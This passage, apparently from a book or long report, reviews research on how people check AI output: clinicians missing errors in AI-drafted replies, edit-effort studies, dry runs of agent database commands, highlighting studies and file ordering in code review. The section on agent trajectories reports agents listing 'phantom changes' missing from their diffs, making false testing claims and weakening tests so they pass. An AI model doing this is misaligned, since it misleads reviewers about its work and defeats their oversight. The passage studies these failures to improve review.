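The OmitEHR tool ranks the sentences instead. Lin and colleagues trained it on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences a clinician would include in a summary. It then lists the top-ranked sentences that the AI's summary does not cover. Two clinicians reviewed its first ten suggestions for each of 25 admissions, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as real omissions. When a general language model did the ranking, the average was 3.3. A tool trained this way will presumably overlook whatever clinicians tend to leave out.

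### New text with no earlier version

If an agent writes a letter from scratch, a diff marks every word as inserted. The marks are no help to the reviewer, who has to judge the whole letter. Many primary care physicians now face this task because AI drafts replies to their patients' online messages.

Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians do it in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them:

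- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that put a child's symptoms down to a stomach virus, when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

For each error, at least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%) missed it. On average, a physician missed the errors in two thirds of the bad drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it without any edits, so at least one in five must have edited the draft and left the error in. A logged edit is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer caught the problem.

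The physicians still liked the drafts. In the survey afterwards, 95% called them helpful, 90% trustworthy and 75% safe to use, and 80% agreed that they reduced mental workload. An organisation that judged the system by asking its reviewers would have concluded that it worked well.

The study was small and involved no real patients. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so it does not show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. It also casts some doubt on the claim that people find omissions especially hard to spot. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. But four drafts are too few to settle the question, and these physicians had the patient's message in front of them, while a clinician checking a note after a consultation may have only their memory.

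In everyday work, too, clinicians leave some AI drafts unchecked. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI for clinical documents at least once a week. These users said they checked about 70% of the AI's output line by line, though they may actually check less. Nearly two thirds had found an error that could have affected a patient's care. Those who trusted AI more tended to check less, but the correlation was modest (rank correlation −0.31).

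Human review is still useful. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### How much editing a draft needs

After a reviewer catches a fault, someone still has to fix the draft. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated that effort at Dartmouth by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. A language model matched the sentences of each reply with the content of the draft. Unmatched content in the reply counted as text the clinician would need to add, and unmatched content in the draft counted as text to delete.

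The best commercial setup was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing the themes that clinicians usually cover. Its drafts contained 43% of the content in clinicians' replies, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched anything in those replies. Seegmiller and colleagues combined the two figures into a single score and concluded that the best models would save clinicians 25% to 26% of their edits. Newer models may well do better.

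The drafts often lacked questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special training or prompting did so in 2%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the drug might require a change of diet. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A hurried reader might find the draft's advice reasonable, and nothing in the draft shows that a question is missing.

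Dartmouth also reports that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would spend writing replies, but the researchers have not yet timed anyone. They assume that a clinician edits until the draft matches the reply they would have written, when most people would leave an acceptable sentence alone. Some of the measured difference also reflects taste. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it saved only 24% of the edits, about the same as the best AI.

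Trials in real clinics have had mixed results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent. Biro's results point to a different problem, since a physician who sends a bad draft unedited saves time but leaves the patient worse off.

### Marking the claims that need checking

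New text has no earlier version, but software can still mark the claims that the reviewer did not supply. Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, built this into an experimental text editor called InkSync. A language model suggests edits inside the author's document, and the author accepts or dismisses each one. Three steps help to keep false claims out:

1. *Warn.* The model labels each edit that would add new information, and the author sees a warning before accepting it. The model does not have to know whether the information is true.
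2. *Verify.* The author can ask for search queries that would help to check the claim, and each one opens in a web browser.
3. *Audit.* Afterwards, the author or someone else opens a view that highlights all the AI-written text still in the document, and marks each piece as verified, incorrect or uncertain.

The warnings were reliable. The researchers checked 200 edits by hand and agreed with the model 97.5% of the time about whether an edit added information.

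They then tested all three steps with 35 people, who adapted a travel agency's sales email for a particular customer and destination. The researchers chose Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia as destinations because participants were unlikely to know them well. To make sure there were errors to find, they secretly told the model to put subtle mistakes in about half of its suggestions. Each participant edited one email without the warnings and search queries and one with them, then audited an email that a participant had edited earlier.

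Participants kept out 23.4% of the inaccurate suggestions without help and 43.5% with warnings and search queries. Adding an audit raised the share of errors stopped or detected to 73%, about three times the share with no support. Much of that gain came from having a second person look for errors with a list of the text to check.

The improvement may be smaller in ordinary use. About half the suggestions were wrong, and the participants' survey answers suggest they had begun to doubt the system. The percentages count only the errors people stopped and leave out the accurate suggestions they rejected, so some of the improvement may come from people rejecting suggestions more readily. Participants also seem to have done the unsupported task first, which would have given them some practice before the supported one.

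Verifying a suggestion also took time, 44 seconds on average. Participants with the tools received about six suggestions but verified only two. Verifying all six would have taken nearly four and a half of their five minutes.

More recently, Bedi and colleagues tested a tool that also flags sentences in a medical summary that the patient's record does not seem to support. On 46 documents, it flagged 88% of the sentences that clinicians had identified as hallucinations. People using the tool may not do as well as that figure suggests, since their gain on omissions was modest. The tool also needs a source to compare with. A patient's record can serve for a summary, but the facts in a letter about holidays in Madagascar could come from anywhere.

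### Commands whose wording hides their effect

Agents also act on running systems, and then the reviewer has to approve a command. Suppose an agent is tidying a customer database and proposes to remove everyone who has not placed an order since 2023:

```
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2024-01-01'
```

The command matches the agent's description, but whether it is safe depends on the data. Suppose the company once bought a rival and copied 1,270 of its customers into the database with a made-up order date of 1 January 1900. Many still order every month through the rival's old website, which never updates that date. The database also deletes a customer's invoices whenever it deletes the customer. The reviewer could not learn any of this from the command.

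A *dry run* works out what a command would affect without carrying it out. Here, a program can keep the condition and replace the deletion with a count:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2024-01-01'
```

A reviewer who expected about 40 lapsed customers and sees 1,312 will know that something is wrong, and a sample of the rows will show the dates from 1900. Some tools have a built-in dry run. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files Git would delete without deleting them.

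The count leaves out the invoices because counting deletes nothing, so it never triggers the second deletion. To catch that deletion, the reviewer needs a *before-and-after preview*, in which a program runs the real command where it can do no lasting damage and compares the state of the system before and after. The program can run the command on a copy of the database or inside a *transaction*, a group of operations that the database can undo together. With a transaction, the program runs the deletion, records what changed and then undoes it.

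| Table | Rows before | Rows after | Rows removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8,400 | 7,088 | 1,312 |
| Invoices | 52,310 | 46,404 | 5,906 |

The preview shows a diff of the system's state instead of the command's text, so the reviewer can judge the consequence directly if she has some idea of what the numbers should be. Before anyone runs the preview, the agent can help by stating how many rows it expects to remove, so that a mismatch stands out.

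If a preview runs a command that deletes a customer and sends a goodbye email, cancelling the transaction afterwards will not unsend the email. Running the preview on a copy with no outside connections prevents this, but the preview may then not show that the command sends emails.

The data can also change while the request waits in the queue. A reviewer might approve the removal of 40 customers on Friday, and by Monday the same command might match 400. To prevent this, the program can save the list of rows in the preview and delete only those, or it can repeat the preview just before running the command and send the request back if the result has changed. The case for previews rests on reasoning about how commands work, not on measured hit rates.

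### What an agent's record of its work can add

The preview should come from the system, because the agent's account of a change can be wrong. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 23,247 agent-written pull requests. The most common mismatch between description and code was a *phantom change*, which is work listed in the description but missing from the diff. A careful reviewer can catch a phantom change by reading the diff, but a false claim about testing is harder to catch because the diff does not show which tests the agent ran.

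That information may be in the agent's *trajectory*, a log of what it read, changed and ran, the results it got, and the reasoning it gave at each step. Estes and colleagues compared such logs with eleven things that code reviewers want to know. An earlier study of 900 review discussions supplied seven of them, including the reason for a change, possible alternatives and whether the change was needed. The researchers added four that matter especially for AI-written code, such as evidence of testing and effects on other code.

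By their assessment, a trajectory fully answers only the question of where the change came from. It gives partial answers to most of the others:

| Reviewer's question | What the log can contain | What the reviewer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Where did this change come from? | The agent, the model and the task it received | Nothing further |
| Does it work? | The checks the agent ran after its last edit, and their results | Whether those checks cover the change |
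| Does it affect other code? | Whether the agent searched for callers, and how many it opened | Whether the callers still work |
| Was it needed? | Whether the agent saw a failure before it began editing | Whether the failure was worth fixing |
| Why this solution? | The agent's stated reasoning and the edits it abandoned | Whether the reasoning is sound |
| Does it need a specialist's knowledge? | Nothing | The whole question |

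In the shipping example, the log might show that the agent found six callers of the function and opened two. The reviewer would then know to look at the other four.

Raw logs are often too long to read during a review, so Estes and colleagues propose a short summary beside the diff. Each item would cite the step it came from, and a program would confirm that the step exists and contains the quoted text. The summary would label reasoning as the agent's explanation and keep it separate from recorded results. Because an agent can pass a test that it wrote badly or weakened, the summary would also distinguish the project's tests from scripts the agent wrote and report whether the agent changed a test between runs.

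These safeguards can confirm that a test passed, but not that the code is right. Some evidence also suggests that reading the log can mislead. Estes and colleagues cite work on automated checkers that became better at choosing between code fixes when they had the agent's trajectory, but could also be misled by the agent's reasoning. Human reviewers may be misled in the same way, especially when the reasoning is fluent and they are short of time.

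Nobody has yet tested the proposed summary on reviewers. Estes and colleagues plan to give people real agent-written pull requests with the diff alone, the raw log or the summary. They will mainly measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes.

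## What highlighting helps reviewers find and what it makes them miss

A yellow background behind "may delete" in the lawyer's contract could mean several things. A *change mark* shows that the words differ from the old version. A *risk mark* shows that a program has flagged a possible error there. A *support mark* shows that the AI has linked the words to something in its source, such as the buyer's instructions. Interfaces often use the same coloured background for all three, so the lawyer may not know which one she is looking at.

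The change mark shows where the two versions actually differ, but the other marks are guesses. A risk mark can flag a good edit, and a support mark can link a bad edit to an instruction that doesn't justify it.

The difference matters most for unmarked text. A clause left unmarked by an exact diff hasn't changed, so the lawyer can usually skim it, unless an edit elsewhere has made it wrong. A risk detector may leave a clause unmarked because the clause is fine or because the detector missed a problem. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking the uncertain parts of a model's answer, warns that users may assume someone has checked the rest. Some methods measure uncertainty by asking a model the same question repeatedly and comparing its answers, so they leave a false claim unmarked if the model makes it every time.

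### How a cue guides the eye

Psychologists have studied cues mostly with pictures and letters. They call it a *search error* when a person misses something by never looking at it, and a *recognition error* when the person looks at it without recognising it. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025), in *Errors in visual search*, tracked people's eye movements to find out which kind of error a cue prevents.

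In each of two experiments, 20 psychology students looked for a letter T among Ls on a noisy grey background. Each display had 24 letters, some nearly invisible, and half of the displays included a T. In some displays, a yellow box surrounded every letter. The boxes showed where the letters were, but not which one was the T.

The boxes reduced misses only for the faintest Ts. When students missed one of these without boxes, they had generally not looked near it. With boxes, they did look near the faint Ts they missed, but failed to recognise them. The students also looked at each spot more briefly with boxes, which might mean the letters had become a little easier to process. Li and colleagues concluded that the boxes worked mainly by guiding students' eyes to places they would otherwise have skipped.

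If the same is true of text, highlighting "may delete" will get the lawyer to look at the words but won't help her much in seeing what is wrong with them. That fits the results on AI-drafted messages to patients, where some physicians edited a draft but left the error in.

These boxes surrounded every letter, so they didn't draw attention away from one letter to another. A diff that marks every edit works in much the same way, but a risk mark singles out a few places and can draw attention away from the others.

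### Why people stop looking early

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, measured this effect with 163 participants, nearly all recruited online. Each display had 12 letters on a background made to look like breast tissue in an X-ray. A third of the displays contained a T, and the rest had only Ls.

One group saw no cues. The other two sometimes saw a red circle around one letter. In the "reliable" group, the circle was around the T in 75% of the displays that contained a T, and around an L in the other 25%. In the "unreliable" group, these figures were reversed. Both groups saw a circle around an L in half of the displays without a T. Nobody told the participants how accurate the circles were.

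| | No circles | Unreliable circles | Reliable circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ts found, all displays | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Ts found when the circle was on the T | – | 84% | 89% |
| Ts found when the circle was on an L | – | 62% | 42% |
| Search time when there was no T and the circle was on an L | 4.4 s (same displays, no circle) | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |

Reliable circles helped overall, but when they were in the wrong place, people found far fewer Ts than they would have with no circles. The search times suggest that people stopped looking too soon, which psychologists call *early quitting*. When there was no T to find, people with reliable circles gave up after 3.3 seconds if a circle was present and 3.5 seconds if not, compared with about 4.4 seconds for the group with no circles. Unreliable circles had no such effect, although people still checked the circled letter first.

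Some early quitting was reasonable. The proportions in the design imply that when a reliable circle was on an L, there was a T somewhere else in about 20% of displays, compared with 43% for unreliable circles. People who had learned this had less reason to keep looking when the circles were reliable. But reviewers have the same reason to stop early, and a better detector strengthens it, because each correct risk mark gives them a little more reason to trust the unmarked text.

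### Cues before or after a first look

One possible remedy is to hide the cues until the reviewer has looked without them. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with mammograms (breast X-rays). Hospitals have long used software that draws boxes around suspicious areas for radiologists to check. Kunar recruited 20 people for each experiment from a university participant pool. Their average age was 19, and they had no earlier training in reading mammograms. An experimenter first taught them to recognise the cancers used in the study.

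Each participant judged 1,000 images in each of two conditions, and 100 of the 1,000 contained a cancer. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of these, marked the wrong place in 20, and was absent from the other 20. A quarter of the 900 healthy images also had a box.

In one condition, the box appeared with the image. In the other, participants first answered without any box, then saw the image again with the box (if it had one) and could change their answer. Kunar compared the share of cancers participants missed in the two conditions.

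| Cancers missed | Box shown at once | Box shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 29% | 21% |
| When the box was on the cancer | 6% | 11% |

Waiting reduced misses overall, mostly because people did much better when the box was in the wrong place. It made no significant difference to false alarms, or to misses when a cancer had no box. But misses nearly doubled when the box was in the right place. Kunar suggests that people who had already answered "no cancer" were inclined to keep that answer and dismiss the box. They also spent only about half a second on the second look, on average, compared with 1.25 seconds on the first.

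The gain may not have come from better discrimination, because sensitivity (*d′*) was about the same overall in both conditions. The decision threshold was lower when the box came later. A lower threshold should also produce more false alarms, and Kunar calls the combination puzzling.

Whether to delay the cues therefore depends on how accurate they are. If a detector almost never marks the wrong place, the reviewer gains little from looking unaided first and will sometimes dismiss a correct mark. Kunar's boxes marked only 60% of the cancers correctly, so the delay could help much more.

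Making the boxes optional led participants to miss more cancers. In Kunar's other experiment, participants could choose to see the box after their first answer, and did so on only 34% of trials. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the box appeared automatically with the image. But they raised fewer false alarms, 17% compared with 30%, probably because they saw fewer misleading boxes.

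Warning people has had limited success too. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) told untrained participants that the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer, but this had little effect. A stronger warning, with an instruction to ignore the boxes, reduced both false alarms and misses when the boxes were wrong. People still benefited from correct boxes, presumably because a bright red box is hard to ignore. But half the images in that experiment contained a growth. When only 10% did, the stronger warning still reduced false alarms but not misses. Bad changes are usually rare in an approval queue, so a designer shouldn't expect a warning banner to prevent many misses.

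All of these experiments used pictures, and participants searched for something they could recognise in a moment. A bad clause takes longer to judge, and text has an order that a patient reader can follow from start to finish. The effects probably go in the same direction for reviewers of AI output, but the percentages don't carry over.

### Marking what people would change

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing which words and symbols to highlight in AI-generated code. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next *tokens*, and the first method marks tokens to which the model gave a low probability. The second marks tokens that a programmer is likely to edit.

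Thirty programmers at a large technology company each did three short tasks. In each task, they had up to ten minutes to fix flawed code from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Each programmer did one task with no highlighting, one with improbable tokens highlighted and one with likely edits highlighted. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same amount of text, about 200 characters across the three tasks.

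Marking likely edits helped somewhat. Programmers finished in 8.6 minutes on average with likely edits marked, 9.3 minutes with no marks and 9.6 minutes with improbable tokens marked, although the difference between likely edits and no marks fell just short of statistical significance. Their code passed 50% of the tests with likely edits marked, 38% with no marks and 30% with improbable tokens marked, but these differences were not significant either. Marking improbable tokens brought no benefit on any measure.

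Highlighting improbable tokens can mark code that is correct. A new variable could have many good names, for example, so the model gives each of them a low probability. In one task, the highlights fell on correct words such as "class" and "return", while the fault was an extra zero. One programmer said there were so many highlights that he ignored them.

To mark likely edits, the researchers asked other programmers to fix the same code, then marked the tokens that at least four out of six had changed. This was close to giving participants an answer key. A real product would lack this advantage because it would have to predict edits to code that nobody had fixed yet.

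Even these marks may have encouraged some people to stop early. In the task with the extra zero, deleting the marked zero was enough to pass all the tests, but the code still failed in one case that the tests didn't cover. About a third of the programmers who saw the mark submitted code with this fault, as did similar shares in the other two conditions. Those who saw the mark submitted the faulty code sooner, after 6.8 minutes, compared with 7.5 without marks and 9.1 with improbable tokens marked. This is weak evidence, because only eight people across the three conditions submitted the faulty code.

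### Professional translators and suspected errors

Translators who correct machine translations do a job much like an approval reviewer's. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 professionals who corrected translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch.

The researchers divided the translators among four versions of the editing screen. One had no marks. Another marked errors predicted by a model trained on translations in which people had labelled the errors, and a third marked places where the translation model's uncertainty seemed high. The fourth, meant as a best case, marked passages that at least two of three other professionals had changed.

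Sarti and colleagues also planted 13 serious errors, such as a missing "not" or a wrong number. Translators with marks corrected 16% to 20% more of these than translators without them. This is the most direct evidence that risk marks help experts correct serious errors in AI output, but it comes from few errors and only three translators per screen in each language.

The marks had little other benefit. No kind made translators consistently faster, and even those based on other professionals' corrections were only modestly better than the automatic ones. Most translators said the marks had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and some found the marks distracting. After noticing unmarked errors, a few started to ignore the marks and check every sentence, which is desirable if the concern is that reviewers stop searching too soon.

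The marks also changed how much people edited. Italian translators with marks edited more than twice as much as those without, while Dutch translators with marks edited about a third less. Some of the extra Italian edits didn't address real faults, and the marks seem to have prompted some people to change text they would otherwise have left alone. In an approval queue, the equivalent would be more false alarms.

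Marks based on the model's uncertainty did about as well here as marks from the trained detector, which seems to conflict with the results for code. But the researchers measured uncertainty differently. They switched off random parts of the translation model, repeated this ten times and marked words whose probability varied a lot, rather than marking every improbable word. They had chosen this measure because it agreed best with earlier human corrections. Both studies suggest that a designer should test marks against what people actually correct.

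### When marks make a wrong answer look right

Highlights that show support for an answer can do more harm, because they give the reviewer a reason to approve it. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which a language model first repeats the question with its key facts marked. The model then writes an answer and marks where it used each fact, so that a reader can match the two by colour.

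The researchers tested whether this helps people check answers by recruiting 63 university students. Each student judged ten AI answers to arithmetic or reading questions as correct or incorrect, and had at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw only answers with marks, and the rest saw the same answers with the marks removed.

| | Average time per answer | Accuracy when the AI was correct | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
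|---|---|---|---|
| With marks | 47.26 seconds | 84.48% (± 20.28) | 54.83% (± 30.13) |
| Without marks | 62.38 seconds | 78.82% (± 28.26) | 72.21% (± 21.99) |

Students with marks were about a quarter faster. They were also better at accepting correct answers, but much worse at rejecting wrong ones. Results varied widely between students (see the ± figures), so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

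If a wrong answer counts as a bad change, the marks lowered the students' hit rate (the share of wrong answers they rejected) from 72% to 55% and their false alarm rate (the share of right answers they rejected) from 21% to 16%. Under the signal detection formulas, these averages give a *d′* that falls from about 1.4 to 1.1 and a *c* that rises from about 0.1 to 0.45. The students became more willing to approve answers and apparently a little worse at telling right from wrong. The marks may have made answers look well founded even when the reasoning between the marked facts was faulty.

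Nguyen and colleagues point out that AI answers are usually right, and estimate that the marks would improve accuracy overall on realistic sets of questions. On their figures, that holds whenever fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. But overall accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In a queue of 1,000 changes with 20 bad ones, the same rates would mean about 55 fewer false alarms and three or four more misses. The marks would then be worth having only if a miss does less than about 16 times as much harm as a false alarm, leaving aside the four hours of reading they would save. (The students' rates might well be different if only 2% of the answers were wrong.)

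Showing uncertainty can also make people agree more with an AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI's answer. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. None of the people worked in medicine, and they could search the web or open links before deciding. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the AI's uncertainty, shown as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading behind individual words.

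Word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0% but did not improve accuracy. With scores for each reasoning step, agreement stayed about the same, but people opened fewer links and searched the web less. Either display might have made people feel that the answer had already been checked. The medical questions were hard and the AI's uncertainty did not predict its errors very well, so scores that predicted errors better might have had better effects.

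### The errors nobody marked

A more recent experiment shows what risk marks can do when they work very well. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to answer quiz questions using AI-written answers about fictional companies. Many of these answers contained a planted error, a statement that the company's documents either contradicted or did not support. Participants could open the documents to check.

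| Display | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|
| No marks | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradictions and unsupported statements | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and written explanations | 86.9% |

Marks clearly helped, but the second colour and the explanations did not bring a statistically clear improvement over the simpler display. Participants still ranked the displays with more information as more useful, so asking reviewers which marks they prefer is a poor way to choose between them.

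The detector in this experiment was unusually good. It flagged all 104 flawed sentences and 19 of the 501 sound ones, so participants could skim unmarked sentences without risk of missing a flawed one. In a separate exploratory test, the researchers deliberately gave people wrong marks, and quiz accuracy was lower.

A detector that misses some errors can lose most of its benefit if reviewers skim the unmarked text. Suppose a long AI-written report contains 100 errors, and a reviewer without marks finds 70 of them. A detector then marks 80 of the errors, and she finds 85% of those, or 68. If she reads the unmarked text as carefully as before, she also finds 70% of the other 20, or 14, for a total of 82. If she skims it and finds only 20% of them, or 4, her total is 72, only 2 more than without marks.

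| Errors marked | How she reads the unmarked text | Marked errors found | Unmarked errors found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normally | – | 70 | 70 |
| 80 | Normally | 68 | 14 | 82 |
| 80 | Skims it | 68 | 4 | 72 |
| 60 | Normally | 51 | 28 | 79 |
| 60 | Skims it | 51 | 8 | 59 |

With a weaker detector that marks 60 errors, a reviewer who skims finds fewer errors than she would without any marks. To find as many, she would have to catch nearly half of the unmarked errors, compared with only a tenth when the detector marks 80.

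The same calculation applies to the experiment with circled letters. People with reliable circles found 89% of the Ts in the 75% of cases where the circle was right and 42% in the other 25%, or about 77% overall. That is well above the 63% that people found without circles. If, when the circle was wrong, people with circles had searched as thoroughly as the group without them, they would have found about 82% overall, so stopping early lost them roughly a quarter of the possible gain.

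The example probably overstates how much the detector helps, because it assumes that the unmarked errors are as easy to find as the others. Moher and colleagues note that, with medical images, software may fail on the same cases that people find hard. Similarly, both the detector and the reviewer could miss a fluent false statement.

### Colour, amount and timing

A change mark and a risk mark should differ in more than colour, because some reviewers are colour-blind. The lawyer's screen could keep coloured backgrounds and strikethrough for changes, and use a dotted underline with the label "possible error" for a detector's guesses. A short label is probably enough, because the written explanations added little in the quiz experiment. The screen should not put a green tick beside clauses without a risk mark, since the detector hasn't shown that they are safe.

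It makes sense to mark every change, because an unmarked change is nearly as hard to find as a difference between two separate printouts. It is harder to decide how many possible errors to mark. Marking more places catches more errors but also produces more false marks, and reviewers may start to ignore them all. The programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted marks on specific pieces of code rather than one score for the whole, and preferred shading to exact percentages. They also wanted to set the level of uncertainty at which the tool marked something. That would reduce clutter, but a reviewer who turns most marks off should know that the tool has detected possible errors it isn't showing her.

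Reviewers should see change marks from the start. For risk marks, the mammogram results support making a first decision without them when a miss would be serious and the detector often fails. The lawyer would read the three edits, decide on each, and then see the detector's marks before anything took effect. The marks should appear automatically, because people who had to ask for them usually didn't. If a mark contradicts her decision, the screen could prompt her for a reason for keeping her decision, so that she doesn't dismiss a correct warning too quickly. None of these studies tested asking for a reason, or any delay, on people approving AI-written text.

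Support marks are the riskiest to show early, since they made students quicker to accept wrong answers. The lawyer could open them after judging an edit, to trace it back to the buyer's instructions. For a corrected cross-reference, where a mistake would do little harm, showing the marks at once may save enough time to justify a few more missed errors.

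## Splitting, ordering and folding a large change

Suppose the agent from the shipping example switches the shipping function from kilograms to grams, updates the six files that call it, and rewrites a test. It also changes how two unrelated files print dates, which nobody asked for. The reviewer receives all of this as one pull request across ten files.

GitHub and most other review tools list changed files alphabetically. The date changes come first because their files are in a folder called `admin`. The shipping function, which nearly everything else depends on, comes ninth, and the test comes last. A designer could split the pull request into parts, put the files in a better order, or *fold* some files, showing only their headings until the reviewer opens them.

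### Why the last file gets less attention

Reviewers comment less on files that appear further down the list. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) found a modest correlation (−0.20) between a file's position and the comments it received in pull requests from 138 Java projects on GitHub. The pattern held after accounting for the number of changed lines and for test files, which tend to come last and get fewer comments anyway. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) found a weaker correlation (−0.12) in 9,475 reviews at the software company JetBrains.

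Comments are an indirect measure, since the last files might simply have fewer problems. Fregnan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 106 people, 72 of them software developers, reviewed five short Java files. Nobody told them that the first and last files each contained a planted bug:

- **The discount bug.** According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off. The code gave the discount only to customers above level 2, so those at level 2 paid full price.
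- **The missing break.** A list of instructions adjusted the shipping cost for each country. The UK entry lacked the `break` command that ends an entry, so the program ran on into the next one and doubled the UK price.

For some participants, the discount bug was in the first file and the missing break was in the last. For the others, these two files were swapped.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
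|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that people had 64% lower odds of finding the discount bug when its file came last rather than first. When the file came first, 34 people found the bug and 22 missed it (odds of 1.55); when it came last, 18 found it and 32 missed it (odds of 0.56). The probability of finding the bug fell by less, from 61% to 36%, a relative drop of about 41%.

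Position made no statistically significant difference for the missing `break`. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that an experienced programmer can recognise a missing `break` as a familiar pattern, while the discount bug requires comparing the code with its documentation. This explanation is plausible, but the results for both bugs were in the same direction, and the experiment is too small to show that position matters more for one than the other.

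The first file was on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet after the researchers revealed the bugs, nearly three quarters of participants said position had not affected whether they found them. Reviewers may well be wrong when they feel they have read everything evenly.

The participants weren't reviewing AI output, but the effect doesn't seem to depend on who wrote the code. In the ten-file pull request, it would favour the date changes over the shipping function.

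### File position and later bug fixes

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for the same effect in a much larger study, *Does Order Matter?*, which covered 330,343 past pull requests from 182 real projects in five programming languages. They checked whether the next pull request to change each file was a bug fix, which would suggest that the earlier review had missed something. The next change was a bug fix for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position.

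The trend is real in the data but very weak. The correlation between position and later bug fixes was 0.022, which means that position accounts for about 0.05% of the variation. (Rahman and colleagues also misquote the earlier experiment, describing bugs in the first file as 64% more likely to be found. For the discount bug, the correct figure is 69%.)

Even this small difference may have little to do with reviewers' attention. A file's alphabetical position depends on its name, which reflects what the file does. A folder called `core` comes before one called `ui`, and core files tend to change often and affect many others, so they may have more bugs wherever they appear in the list. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this problem and did not control for how complex each file was or how often it changed.

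The difference between the two percentages may also partly reflect the size of the pull request rather than the file's position, because only pull requests with at least thirty files have a thirtieth. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by the same team, 57.6% said they used an order other than alphabetical, so a file's place in the list is only a rough guide to when someone read it.

"Involved in a later fix" is also a loose measure of missed bugs. The researchers counted a change as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error". Two experienced developers checked a sample of these labels and nearly always agreed with them. But a correct label does not show which change introduced the bug. If someone edits a file in March and someone else fixes a bug in it in June, the bug might date from January, but the measure still counts it as one the March reviewer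 missed. The analysis also covers only files that somebody changed again, which helps explain why the overall rate is as high as 57%.

Pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate of later fixes. The rate was 35.1% for exactly ten files, compared with over 60% for two or three and over 59% for more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that small changes give reviewers too little context and large ones give them too much to read. That could be true, but such a steep dip might also come from a few projects that make many routine ten-file changes. The researchers advise against treating ten files as a target.

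Their result on comments is easier to interpret. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. If a file in a two-file pull request had a 50% chance of a comment, a file in an eleven-file one would have about a 31% chance. Reviewers evidently don't write proportionally more comments on larger changes, although careful readers may have found nothing to say about some of the files without comments.

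Files that later needed a fix had received slightly more comments than the others, so many comments on a file are poor evidence that it is safe. Comments may still be useful, because difficult code probably attracts both comments and bugs.

### Choosing a better order

Many reviewers already review files in their own order. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) examined the sequence of review comments in 100 popular Java and Python projects, looking for reviewers who started with the tests, the largest changes, or the files most similar to the pull request's description. According to Rahman and colleagues, 44.6% of reviewers in that study did not follow alphabetical order. But *CG-Diff* notes that reviewers stayed closer to alphabetical order when they commented on more files, perhaps because they had no better plan. The default order may therefore matter most for the largest changes.

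Putting the largest changes first is easy to program, but there is little evidence that it helps. Bagirov and colleagues scored each order by how near the top it would have placed the files that reviewers commented on. On a scale where 1 means that a commented file always comes first, the largest-first order scored 0.560 and alphabetical order scored 0.538. The comparison probably favors alphabetical order, because reviewers had seen the files in that order and tended to comment on those near the top. The same bias would explain why alphabetical order scored higher than random order (0.491).

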